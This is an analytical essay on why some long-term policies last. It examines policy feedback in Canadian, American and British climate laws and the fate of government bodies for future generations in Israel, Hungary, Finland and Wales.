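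Better evidence would come from comparing places that changed one institution at a time with similar places that did not. Researchers would still need to find out why some places made the change. If a city creates an investment board just after a flood, when voters are already willing to pay for better defences, researchers may credit the board with spending that the flood would have caused anyway.

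## Whether climate laws created lasting supporters

Canada's pension reform lasted partly because the federal government could not undo it alone. Most long-term policies lack this protection, so they need people who will defend them after they pass. Some political scientists think a well-designed policy can create that support itself.

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy, once adopted, on who supports or opposes it afterwards. When it works in the policy's favour, it goes roughly like this:

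1. A law pays or employs people, for example by subsidising wind farms.
2. They notice the benefit and connect it with the law.
3. They organise to protect it, through trade associations, unions or their votes.
4. Politicians who would like to repeal the law expect to lose more by doing so than they would gain.

In CAST's *Will Labour’s Climate Policies Stick?* (2026), Mitya Pearson of the University of Warwick traces the idea to the political scientist Paul Pierson. Pearson adds that feedback can also be negative, when people resent a policy and organise against it.

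Sequencing is a way to get the helpful kind of feedback first. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, recommend that governments start with subsidies and targeted rules that build up clean industries, and charge polluters once those industries are strong enough to support the charge. Their slogan for this is "carrots buy sticks". Economists usually prefer to start with the charge because it cuts emissions more cheaply. According to CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, Meckling and colleagues accept that subsidies may be less efficient but think subsidies make later regulation politically possible.

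The strategy relies on concentrated benefits. If ten solar companies share $1 billion a year from a policy, each has $100 million at stake and will hire lobbyists to protect it. The same money shared among 100 million households comes to $10 each, and few of them will write a letter to defend it.

### Canada's carbon charge

From 2019, Canada's federal government taxed fuel in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own, and returned most of the money to households. The rebate depended on province and household size, so a family that burned less fuel paid less tax but got the same rebate.

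When the charge ended, it stood at $80 a tonne of carbon dioxide, which Krugel (2025), in *From the gas tank to the furnace, consumer carbon charge disappears*, converts to 17.6 cents per litre of petrol and about $4 per gigajoule of natural gas. A family that used 500 litres of petrol and 25 gigajoules of gas in three months would have paid

500 × $0.176 + 25 × $4 = $188

The last quarterly rebate for a family of four in Ontario was $302, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

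This calculation leaves out indirect costs, such as higher prices in shops. The government said 80% of households got back more than they paid. The C.D. Howe Institute's *From Rebate to Rate Cut* cites a more cautious estimate by the economist Leslie Shiell, in which at least half of households came out ahead in only four of the eight provinces covered. So some of the people who thought they were losing money were probably right.

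Many others didn't know they were getting a rebate. Researchers surveyed the same group of Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In July 2019, after almost everyone had filed the tax return that delivered the first rebate, only 55% of Ontario respondents knew their household had received one. In Saskatchewan, 75% knew, but the average guess at its size was $268, while the true average was $444.

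The researchers then tested whether better information would help by showing half of 605 people in the two provinces a copy of their own tax return with the correct rebate displayed prominently. Support for the carbon price did not change. People who saw the figure became more likely to believe that they paid more than they got back, with the shift concentrated among Conservative supporters. Perhaps they already thought the tax cost them a great deal, and the rebate looked small in comparison.

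The government later made the payments easier to notice. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, which campaigned for the policy, complains in *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate* that the money was buried in tax forms until 2021 and then arrived as quarterly deposits with unclear labels. A clearer name, the Canada Carbon Rebate, seems to have helped a little. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish?* (2024), about half of people in the eligible provinces were certain they had received a rebate, up from two in five a few months earlier. But only 19% of respondents thought they came out ahead, and 40% of Canadians wanted to abolish the tax.

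Three-quarters of people who thought they paid more than they got back wanted the tax abolished, compared with 9% of those satisfied with their rebate. The tax-return experiment suggests that this gap is not a strong argument for more publicity. People who already dislike the tax, or the party that introduced it, may be less willing to believe they gain from it.

Support fell even as people got used to the payments, from 65% in December 2021 to 46% in October 2023, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*. Prices in general were rising quickly, and Conservative politicians blamed the carbon tax for the cost of living.

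The Liberal government that created the charge also ended it. Mark Carney, who replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, set the rate to zero from 1 April by regulation. Parliament repealed the charge in March 2026 (Department of Finance Canada, *Legislation to make life more affordable receives Royal Assent*, 2026). In *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, Logg-Scarvell (2025) found officials and think tanks who had defended carbon pricing, but no grassroots movement for it, even though millions of households were about to lose several hundred dollars a year or more in rebates.

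### The charge that industry accepted

The same Canadian law included a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, and that price survived. Companies pay only for emissions above a benchmark for their industry, and those that emit less earn credits they can sell. Logg-Scarvell reports that most big businesses came to accept this system and that many argued for keeping it, because they wanted to know what rules their investments would face.

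The system has weakened, though. In December 2025, Alberta, the centre of the oil industry, changed its version, and the price of credits there fell as low as $17 a tonne. The federal government could have imposed its own system but chose not to (Global News, *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation*, 2026). In May 2026, the two governments agreed on an official price of $130 by 2035, and Ottawa adopted the same schedule for the whole country. The previous government had planned to reach $170 by 2030.

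The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026) reports that the Canadian Climate Institute expects little benefit from the deal. Michael Bernstein, head of the climate group Clean Prosperity Canada, calls it modest progress because he doubts the old plan would have worked. Mondaq's *Future Of Canada’s Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement also sets a minimum price for Alberta's credits, starting at $60 in 2030. Industry's acceptance kept the system in place, but companies accept a carbon price more easily when it is low.

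### The Inflation Reduction Act

The United States came closer to the sequence that Meckling and colleagues recommend. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for wind and solar farms, battery factories, electric cars and much else. Mihan and Fankhauser estimate that the credits were worth up to $730 billion over ten years (*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, 2025).

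Democrats passed the law without any Republican votes. But *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to districts with Republican representatives. CSIS describes this as a deliberate attempt to make repeal harder.

Many observers expected it to succeed. Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, based partly on how much money their districts received. In February 2025, an energy analyst quoted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden’s climate strategy to the test* expected most of the credits to survive because of these local benefits. That week, the House was already preparing to vote on rolling back the law's fee on methane from oil and gas operations, one of its few charges.

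Some Republicans and businesses did defend the credits. Elliott reports in *House Republicans’ ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ Might Kill Jobs* that fourteen House Republicans asked their leaders to soften the repeal. Some Republican senators warned that ending the credits would disrupt investment, and an association of companies that buy clean power lobbied to keep them.

But nearly all House Republicans voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the credits. The Spokesman-Review looked at the 20 districts due to gain most from the clean energy manufacturing credit. Republicans represented 17 of them, and all 17 voted for the bill. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, one of the Republicans who had supported the credits and then voted to cut them was Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs connected with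 the Inflation Reduction Act. The final House vote was 218 to 214, so two more Republicans could have stopped the bill by voting no.

Besides its energy provisions, the bill contained tax cuts, money for border security and most of the rest of President Trump's programme. Republican representatives had to weigh some local jobs against a fight with their own president, and a party strategist told The Spokesman-Review that members thought they were better off backing the bill. A separate vote on the energy credits might have gone differently.

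Trump signed the law on 4 July 2025. It phases out the credits for new wind and solar farms by the end of 2027, except for projects that began construction early enough, and it ended the credits for electric cars and rooftop solar within months. It kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* notes that Congress also tightened the rules on where components come from and on foreign involvement.

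The surviving credits may have had more influential supporters. Oil companies can use the carbon capture credit, and utilities that own nuclear plants can use the nuclear one. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes how polluting industries that can clean up have begun to join environmental groups in asking for public money. This is still a kind of policy feedback, but it mostly protects technologies that established companies already want.

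By mid-2026, forecasters expected the United States to add only about as much clean energy capacity as they had predicted before the 2022 law, according to *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026).

### Liking the wind farm, voting for repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act changed some people's opinions. In *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, Balkir (2026) compared American counties that depended heavily on fossil fuels. Those with unemployment at or above the national average qualified for larger renewable energy credits, while the others got the ordinary ones. The counties that qualified for larger credits had 33% more renewable capacity than the others, but only 11% more after Balkir removed projects that companies had planned before the law.

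Support for state rules that require a minimum amount of renewable energy rose 5 percentage points more in the bonus counties than in the others. Among Republicans weakly attached to their party, it rose by 10.5 points from about 50%. Construction wages rose by 7%, which may explain part of the change. Support also rose among parents, whichever party they supported, perhaps because renewable projects pay local taxes that help fund schools.

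So far, the subsidies seem to have increased support for more subsidies, but support for regulating carbon emissions did not rise in the same way. This casts some doubt on the sequencing strategy, which needs people who gain from subsidies to accept stricter rules later. However, two years may be too short to judge, and Meckling and colleagues were thinking mainly of support from companies.

The subsidies also won the Democrats few votes. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, found that the new investment had no general effect on the 2024 presidential election. It moved 2 to 3 points of the vote towards the Democrats only in places under pressure from both lost industry and the move away from fossil fuels. Another analysis found that the bonus for fossil fuel areas reduced the Democratic vote share by about 0.4 points.

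One reason may be that voters credited the wrong politician. A governor can attend the opening of a factory that was built because of a federal tax credit. DeSmith, writing for Harvard University, describes research in which voters gave more credit for clean energy projects to their state's governor than to President Biden, even when they had noticed the projects near their homes.

The law also had less than three years to create supporters. By the time the House was debating the cuts, companies had announced $843 billion in clean energy investment since 2022 but spent only $321 billion, or 38%, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks*. Factories that were still unbuilt had no workers who could write to Congress to defend the credits, which might have been much harder to cut in 2032.

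### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has lasted much longer, through seven changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party. Labour introduced it with support from nearly every MP, and in 2019 a Conservative government strengthened its 2050 target to net zero, meaning Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits.

The Act requires each government to set legal limits on emissions for five-year periods, well over a decade ahead, after taking advice from an independent committee. In 2026, the Labour government committed to cutting emissions by 87% from 1990 levels by 2040 (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*). A government that wants to do less has to miss a published target or change the law, and either is more embarrassing than quietly doing nothing.

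Policy feedback explains only part of this survival, because the Act itself pays nobody. An analysis for the Confederation of British Industry found that the net zero economy supports 1.1 million workers, but most of them depend on particular subsidies and regulations and may not think of the Act as protecting their jobs. The Act also needed little defending for most of its history, because the main parties agreed on it.

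The Conservatives no longer support the Climate Change Act and promised in October 2025 to repeal it if they win a majority, according to Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK, a rival party on the right, has also promised repeal. The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repeal in the House of Commons on 2 September 2026, but the party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings, in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, suggests this was because Bowie had just become the party's energy spokesman, and the procedure he was going to use is meant for MPs without such posts.

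Governments can also keep their climate targets while weakening the policies that would meet them. The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham's Labour government cut about £3 billion from the energy department's budget in October 2026, including subsidies for heat pumps and solar panels. In November, ministers were expected to lower the target for electric car sales. Only 17% of people named the environment as a top issue, whereas in 2019 it ranked above the economy.

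### Comparing the four policies

| | Canada's consumer charge | Canada's industrial charge | Inflation Reduction Act | Britain's Climate Change Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefits | Rebates that many people missed | Few for the public | New projects, often credited to governors | Few, since the Act pays nobody |
| Who gained | Millions of households | Companies with credits to sell | Companies and workers, largely in Republican districts | Clean industries, indirectly |
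| Parties behind it | Liberals, against Conservative opposition | Liberals, with later acceptance by industry | Democrats only | Nearly all |
| How a government could end or weaken it | Regulation | Changes to federal or provincial rules | Simple majorities in Congress and the president's signature | Ordinary Act of Parliament |
| Late 2026 | Abolished | In force, with a lower planned price | Wind and solar credits ending, some others kept | In force, but two parties promise repeal |

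The two Canadian charges are the most useful comparison because they began in the same law under the same government. The charge on companies survived after the charge on households ended. This fits the idea that a small number of organised companies can protect a policy better than millions of households. But drivers saw the household charge every time they bought petrol, while few people saw the one on companies. The company charge may have survived because voters didn't notice its costs, whether or not companies supported it.

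Concentrated benefits were not enough to save the American wind and solar credits. Cross-party authorship looks more promising, since politicians are reluctant to attack something their own party helped to create. But parties write laws together when they already agree, and that agreement may be what protects the law. The British parties wrote the Act together, yet the Conservatives still turned against it once their views changed.

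None of the four laws had strong legal protection. An ordinary parliamentary majority could repeal Britain's Act, so its long survival reflects what politicians wanted, at least until recently. The Canada Pension Plan is better protected against a government that changes its mind, because the provinces have a veto.

A policy may also last because it requires little. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger told Global News that it is hard to find a place with a high, economy-wide carbon price that has avoided a serious backlash. Australia's conservatives repealed a carbon price after winning the 2013 election, but the country later had emissions limits for large polluters that the government hardly enforced. Logg-Scarvell describes how officials quietly kept the system ready, and a Labor government made it the country's main climate policy after 2022. A weak law that is never repealed can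 therefore be useful, but only if a later government wants to strengthen it.

### Policies that succeed when nothing happens

Unlike a wind farm, a prevented pandemic is invisible to voters. Canadians often failed to notice money in their own bank accounts, so they are unlikely to notice that a policy kept them from getting ill. Voters rarely reward governments for flood defences, and they are even less likely to reward them for preventing a pandemic.

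Pandemic prevention creates some visible winners. Vaccine manufacturers want steady orders, laboratories want contracts to test wastewater, and epidemiologists want jobs. These groups are small and organised, and they know which budget pays them. They could support prevention as industry supported Canada's second carbon price, especially if legislators from several parties have a factory or laboratory in their districts. The American experience suggests that they would still lose if a president made cutting the programme a test of loyalty.

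Their interests also differ from the public's. A company that makes an old vaccine gains from selling it to the government's stockpile, even if a different vaccine would now protect more people. Such supporters could keep the spending going long after it stopped reducing the risk. A government could limit the problem by paying for results it can test, such as how quickly laboratories detect a harmless test sample, and by making companies compete for contracts again every few years.

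Advocates could also choose measures with benefits that people notice in ordinary years. Better ventilation in schools would reduce the spread of a new virus, and it would also mean fewer colds and fewer days off work for parents. If Balkir is right that parents warmed to renewable energy because it helped local schools, they might defend clean air in classrooms for similar reasons. Stockpiles of protective suits and refuges for survivors of a catastrophe have no such group to defend them.

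## Government bodies for future generations: which lasted and which did not

Some governments have appointed people to speak for future generations. Israel created a parliamentary commission for this purpose in 2001 and let it lapse after five years. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 but removed most of the office's independence in 2012. A Finnish parliamentary committee and a Welsh commissioner have lasted longer. Surveys suggest that the public likes many such bodies, but politicians decide whether to create and keep them.

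### Why governments neglect the future

John and MacAskill divide the causes of political short-sightedness into ignorance, motives and institutions. Officials know more about the recent past than about the future, so they tend to repeat whatever worked last time. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, some may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of forecasting from what was known about the new virus. Politicians also care most about themselves, their friends and their communities, all of whom are alive now.

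Even well-informed, public-spirited ministers work within institutions that reward quick results. Elections come every two to five years, official estimates of what a law will cost rarely cover more than a decade, and news coverage puts pressure on ministers to react immediately. Elections may matter less than this suggests, since Canadian local politicians were no more short-sighted when an election was near. But if short-termism has several causes, removing one may achieve little, so John and MacAskill propose four reforms.

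| Proposal | What it would do | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute inside government | Report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies | A majority of legislators, who could also cut its budget later |
| Posterity impact assessment | Make the sponsors of a bill publish its effects on later generations | The legislators whose own bills would need assessing |
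| Futures assembly | Give the government advice from randomly chosen citizens | Ministers and party leaders, who would lose some control of the agenda |
| Legislative house for the future | Approve or block every law | Enough politicians, and in some countries voters, to change the constitution |

A research institute would be the easiest kind of body to create. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has made the country's civil servants more receptive to warnings about unlikely disasters. One analysis found that the US Office of Technology Assessment's studies of synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion, but Congress still abolished the office.

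Impact assessments could rely on a weak penalty, embarrassment, because opponents could quote a bill's harmful effects against its sponsors. A stronger version might make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect a bill to do, but it is hard to imagine them voting for that. John Bird introduced a bill in the British House of Lords that took the weaker approach. It would have required public bodies to assess the effects of their proposals at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they didn't need to, but it did not become law.

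There is some evidence that governments listen to citizens' assemblies. Ireland's 100-member assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it influenced the country's climate plan. But Irish politicians chose the questions, whereas the assembly John and MacAskill propose would set its own agenda.

The new legislative house would be the hardest to create. Its members would mostly be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts, and it could block any law that the other house passed. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states would normally have to approve such a change. If the new house replaced the Senate, senators would have to vote to abolish their own seats. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and suggest working towards it over decades or centuries.

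John had earlier compiled *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019), a list of 33 possible reforms. One would let a minority of legislators delay or veto a bill that they thought showed contempt for future generations. The list was the start of a project to judge each reform partly by whether it was politically feasible and whether people with short-term interests could take it over. The second test matters for the minority veto because any party losing a vote could claim to be defending future generations.

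### An assembly that the next generation would judge

Future people cannot reward or punish the members of a futures assembly. John prefers a youth assembly to extra votes for the young, and its design is meant to solve this problem. Members would be chosen from voters under 40, and a later assembly would set their pension bonuses after 30 years, when they would still be young enough to enjoy the money.

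The judges would have bonuses at stake too. The 2030 assembly would have to please the 2060 assembly, which in turn would want to please the 2090 assembly. If the 2060 assembly expected its successors to care about clean rivers, it would have a reason to reward the 2030 assembly for protecting them. In principle, this would extend each assembly's concern far beyond 30 years.

But the incentive may be weak. To someone who discounts money at 5% a year, a bonus of £100,000 in 30 years is worth about £23,000 today. Members would also have to trust later governments to pay it. And because the assembly could only advise, the people judging it would often have to guess what would have happened if the government had taken its advice. An assembly that correctly warned of a high flood risk might also seem wrong if no flood came.

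Members may not need a financial incentive. John cites a Japanese survey in which a sizeable minority of parents chose a different party when voting on their children's behalf than when voting for themselves. This suggests people can take representing someone else seriously, though parents know their children much better than anyone can know people living in 2090.

Under John's proposal, the government would have to read and reply to the assembly's advice. The assembly would have good pay, expert help and a strong media team, so voters would notice if politicians ignored it. John would not give it stronger powers for now, arguing that governments abolish such bodies mainly because they have too much formal power. The history of Israel's commission supports only part of that explanation.

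### Israel's commission, 2001 to 2006

In March 2001, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law creating a commissioner for future generations. The bill's six sponsors were all from Shinui, a small secular party led by Yosef Lapid.

The commissioner covered 12 subjects, including the environment, health, education and the economy. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016) describes how the office worked:

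1. Parliamentary staff sent the commissioner every bill.
2. The commissioner chose which bills mattered to future generations.
3. The committees handling those bills had to invite the commissioner to their discussions and allow reasonable time to prepare an opinion.
4. Members received a summary of the opinion with the bill before they voted.

Israel's commissioner for future generations could demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies, although a minister could refuse on grounds such as national security. A panel of three legislators and three academics proposed candidates, who had to have stayed out of party politics for at least two years. The Speaker then appointed the commissioner for five years. The Knesset funded the office through a separate item in its own budget, so the commissioner depended on the politicians whose bills he criticised.

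The commissioner's most significant power was the right to enough time, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), because it allowed him to delay a bill. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge and the only person to hold the post, rarely used it. When he did, he acted informally and behind the scenes, since an open delay could antagonise every side.

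Shoham later reported that the office had dealt with 273 matters in five years, about one a week, including 93 bills. It produced 145 position papers and opinions. He also credited it with starting the Knesset's work on raising the retirement age. But Israel's pension funds were already in crisis, so the Knesset might have acted without it.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor. Shinui, the party that had created the commission, lost all its seats in that year's election. The post was still empty in 2010, when legislators Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni proposed repealing the law. *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), the minutes of a Knesset committee meeting on their bill, records an unusually frank argument about whether anyone should represent future generations.

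Gafni, from an ultra-Orthodox party, did not want another supervisor. He complained that legislators already had to worry about their own legal advisers, the state auditor and the Supreme Court. He particularly disliked the title, because the Hebrew word for "commissioner" was also used for the official who governed Palestine under British rule. Rachel Adatto, from the centrist party Kadima, argued that the office had become unnecessary because legislators had learned to think about the environment since 2001 and the environment ministry had grown stronger.

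Levin, who chaired the meeting, had a more fundamental objection. He wanted information about the long-term effects of laws, which the Knesset's research centre could supply, but he did not want an official to tell him which effects were good. He said he could debate another legislator as an equal, but not an oracle. His example was a forecast that Bedouin settlements in the Negev desert would spread. One legislator might welcome this, another might see it as a danger to the country, and a third might look for a compromise. Voters had elected all three to argue about it.

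Dov Khenin, a left-wing legislator, replied that facts alone were not enough, because politicians faced constant pressure to think about the short term and someone needed to argue for the long term. He said politicians would still be free to reject the advice. Shoham added that nobody had used his opinions to challenge legislators in court during his five years in office.

The commission's defenders offered several concessions. Shoham was willing to accept a different title and give up the power to delay bills. Nitzan Horowitz, another left-wing legislator, suggested a smaller staff, a ban on discussing foreign policy and defence, and a chance to replace the commissioner after each election. None of this satisfied Levin, and the committee approved the repeal bill by four votes to one. The Knesset passed it in December 2010.

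Cost also contributed to the decision. According to Akerman and Garma, in *נציבות הדורות הבאים*, an Israeli policy paper on the commission, some of the staff moved to the research centre, which provides information but does not recommend policies. This was the division of labour Levin wanted.

Shoham gave the committee a different explanation for the commission's end. He said efforts to close it began after a change of prime minister and Speaker, and followed cases in which it had supported long-term plans that hurt particular interests. Levin replied that this view was the problem, because it assumed the commissioner could see the common good and that everyone who disagreed was selfish.

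Five legislators proposed a new commission in the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021), but the bill did not become law. Akerman and Garma would put a new commission under the prime minister and give it power to make ministries carry out its plans. This would avoid a quarrel over who supervises the Knesset, but the commission would depend on a prime minister who might have little interest in the distant future.

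### Hungary's ombudsman, 2008 to 2012

Hungary had a stronger office, which parliament created in 2007. Environmental campaigners had been calling for one since around 2000. The first ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. Shoham told the Knesset that Hungary had followed Israel's example.

Fülöp could investigate complaints from the public, take part in court cases and ask authorities to suspend decisions that threatened serious environmental damage. Israel's commissioner mainly commented on laws before they passed, whereas Fülöp could also intervene against a particular factory or road. For example, he opposed a straw-burning power plant near the Tokaj vineyards. These powers were bound to make him enemies among investors and the officials who had approved their projects.

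Hungary's 2011 constitution protects farmland, forests and drinking water for future generations. But The Solutions Journal reports that in 2012 the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy who needed a general ombudsman's approval to use the office's powers. Civil society groups and similar officials in other countries protested.

John and MacAskill cite Israel and Hungary as evidence that powerful bodies for the future are still too partisan to survive a change of government. This may be true of Hungary, but the government there had a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the constitution, and it merged the ombudsmen for future generations and for minorities into one general office. A weaker ombudsman for future generations might therefore have lost its independence too.

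Hungary's deputy still exists, so a list of surviving institutions would include Hungary's. The list would omit the most important change, that someone else now decides whether the deputy can act.

### Finland's committee

Finland's parliament set up a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are legislators from different parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's response. The committee also studies the effects of new technology.

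The committee does not normally decide whether bills pass, so it has had few chances to anger anyone. Its members are elected too, so a Finnish legislator could not easily make Levin's complaint. They take what they learn back to their parties, and a party that abolished the committee would give up its own seats on it.

A drawback of this arrangement is that nobody on the committee has the sole job of defending future people. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a bachelor's thesis comparing the Welsh and Israeli bodies, treats the Finnish committee as a doubtful case because it promotes an interest in the future without formally representing future people. The committee's influence is also hard to measure. A member who votes for a long-term policy may have been persuaded by serving on the committee, or may have asked to join because they already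 cared about the future.

### Wales's law and its commissioner

Wales also has a commissioner, but the role is only one part of the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which a Labour government introduced. The Act requires the Welsh government, local councils, health boards and other public bodies to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also consider the long term, try to prevent problems and involve the people their decisions affect.

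The commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A public body must follow a formal recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same objective. The commissioner cannot block a law or cancel a project. In its early years, the office cost about £1.5 million a year, or 50p per person in Wales.

The best-known dispute was over a plan to build a new section of the M4 motorway around Newport, which would have cost well over £1 billion. Businesses and many commuters wanted the road to relieve traffic jams, and a planning inspector recommended it after a long public inquiry. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that it was the wrong way to meet the country's needs under the Act. Mark Drakeford, the Labour first minister, rejected the road in June 2019.

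Drakeford gave both the cost and the environmental damage as reasons for his decision against the road. He might have made the same decision without a commissioner, though campaigners for the Act often treat it as a victory. Howe's opposition probably made the decision easier to defend, but it also gave the road's supporters a reason to resent her office. The Welsh Conservatives continued to call for the road.

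The Act's duties are less strict than they sound. In 2019, campaigners tried to use it in court to stop a school closure, but the judge refused to let the case proceed, finding the law too general and aspirational to be used that way. A council can usually show that it considered the long term even if it chose the cheaper option. This flexibility limits what the Act can achieve, but it also means few politicians have needed to repeal it to carry out their own policies.

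Von Knebel's 2023 study, which Kopča summarises, rated nine national institutions for future generations on a scale from 0 to 5. Wales's institution scored highest, at 4.1, and Israel's scored 1.5. New Zealand's Commission for the Future, which lasted from 1977 to 1982, scored lowest, at 1.2. Longevity was one of the seven criteria, so early abolition lowered a body's score, and the ratings cannot be used to show that better bodies last longer. They also do not identify what each institution changed.

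Kopča interviewed one senior figure each from the Welsh and Israeli bodies, and recommends a broad legal framework, close work with public bodies and clear explanations of what the office is for. The advice is sensible, but two cases and two interviews are too few to tell which of the many differences between Wales and Israel mattered.

One difference is that the Welsh Act had friendly governments for its first 11 years. Labour led every Welsh government from 1999 until a new government took office in May 2026, so until then no party had inherited a commissioner created by its opponents. An ordinary majority in the Welsh parliament could repeal the Act.

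The commissioner's office entered another controversy in November 2026, when it called for a pause on AI data centres. Developers can ignore the call unless the government acts on it, but it sets the commissioner against investment that many politicians want, much as the M4 did. How the new government treats the commissioner when they disagree will be better evidence of the Act's durability than its first 11 years.

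### Duties and declarations

Far more governments have promised to consider future generations than have created an office to do it. Kopča cites a finding that 41% of the world's constitutions mentioned future generations in 2021. Courts have mostly declined to enforce these clauses, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular decision will harm people who do not yet exist. An exception came in 1993, when the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children, represented by their parents, to challenge logging licences on behalf of generations not yet born.

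The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, along with a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take the long term into account in their decisions and agreed to hold a high-level meeting in 2028 to review progress. The declaration is not a treaty, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

The European Union published a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. Such a strategy sets out what the European Commission intends to do, but does not give member states new legal duties. Those would require legislation, which national governments and the European Parliament would normally have to approve.

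Governments agreed to these texts easily because they gave up little by doing so. A declaration can still be useful if campaigners quote it when a government breaks its word, or if officials use it to justify a new programme. But support for the declaration does not show that the same governments would accept an independent ombudsman.

In a survey of such institutions, González-Ricoy discusses two ways governments can do more than make promises. They can transfer decisions to independent bodies that don't face elections, or bind politicians to rules they can't break without consequences. The Welsh Act is a mild example of the second approach. Israel's commission did neither. It could slow politicians down and criticise them, but they still made every decision.

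### Whether weak bodies last longer

Finland's committee has little power and has lasted more than 30 years, while Hungary's ombudsman had much more power but kept it for only four. These cases suggest that bodies with little power survive because they don't threaten anyone.

However, some weak bodies were also short-lived. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only write reports, and New Zealand's commission could only study the future and advise. Both lost their funding or legal basis under politicians who did not want them.

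Israel's commission fits the theory least well. Its power to delay bills annoyed some legislators, but when Shoham offered to give up that power, Levin still wanted to abolish the commission. Levin's main complaint was that an official with high public standing put him at a disadvantage in any argument about what future generations needed. John wants youth assemblies to have this sort of standing, so that politicians who ignore them suffer politically. An assembly with no formal powers could therefore provoke the same reaction if it won the public's respect.

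Vague responsibilities make that reaction more likely. Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, studied four national institutions and found that none had a precise definition of "future generations". The Israeli bill of 2021 did define the term, as everyone not yet born who will belong to the country's population. But defining who future generations are does not settle what they would want, and a commissioner who has to guess can be accused of promoting a personal agenda.

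Politicians' sense of ownership may matter as much as formal power. Finnish legislators run their own committee, and Welsh Labour stayed in government after creating the commissioner. In Israel, the party that founded the commission lost all its seats in parliament just as the first commissioner's term ended, and even legislators who cared about the environment thought they could do the commission's work themselves. None of these bodies paid benefits to a large group of people who would miss them, so none could rely on policy feedback for protection.

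How long a body lasts is also a poor measure of its success. Suppose a strong ombudsman improves four decisions a year and lasts five years, while a weak committee improves one decision every two years and lasts 40. Both improve 20 decisions in total. Which is better depends on how important those decisions are and whether abolishing the ombudsman discourages people from creating a similar body. A short-lived body with real power could be more useful than a permanent one that nobody listens to if the danger may arrive within the next decade.

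A new body might gain some durability and some power by starting as an adviser, building support in several parties, and asking for specific powers later. John and MacAskill recommend something like this. But no country has yet turned an advisory body for future generations into one with a veto, and politicians who accepted an adviser because it was harmless may well refuse to give it more power.

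### How other groups without votes gained protection

Supporters of these bodies sometimes see future people as the next group to gain political inclusion, after poor men, women and colonised peoples, most of whom eventually won some political rights. This history is less encouraging than it looks, because those groups could usually put pressure on the people who excluded them, which future people cannot do.

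British workers could strike and riot, and industrialisation brought them together in cities, where they could organise more easily. Women campaigned, broke the law and did work that governments needed in wartime. Enslaved people in Jamaica launched a major revolt in 1831, less than two years before the British parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Moral argument also mattered, and abolitionists in Britain had campaigned for decades. But elites were more likely to make concessions when refusing threatened their own interests, and widespread acceptance of the excluded group often came only afterwards.

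Workers may gain bargaining power as societies grow richer, but people who will be born in 2150 gain none, because they cannot strike or revolt. It would therefore be a mistake to expect political rights to keep spreading until they reach future generations.

Groups with little or no power have sometimes gained legal protection. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and in 1833 it limited the hours that children could work in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. Both groups depended on adults who cared about them, and sometimes on adults who wanted the same laws for other reasons. Future people also depend on others to act for them, but nobody can see them suffering.

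When parliament abolished slavery, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment was unjust, but it weakened opposition from people who had the power to obstruct the law. Advocates for the future may face similar choices when a policy threatens an established industry.

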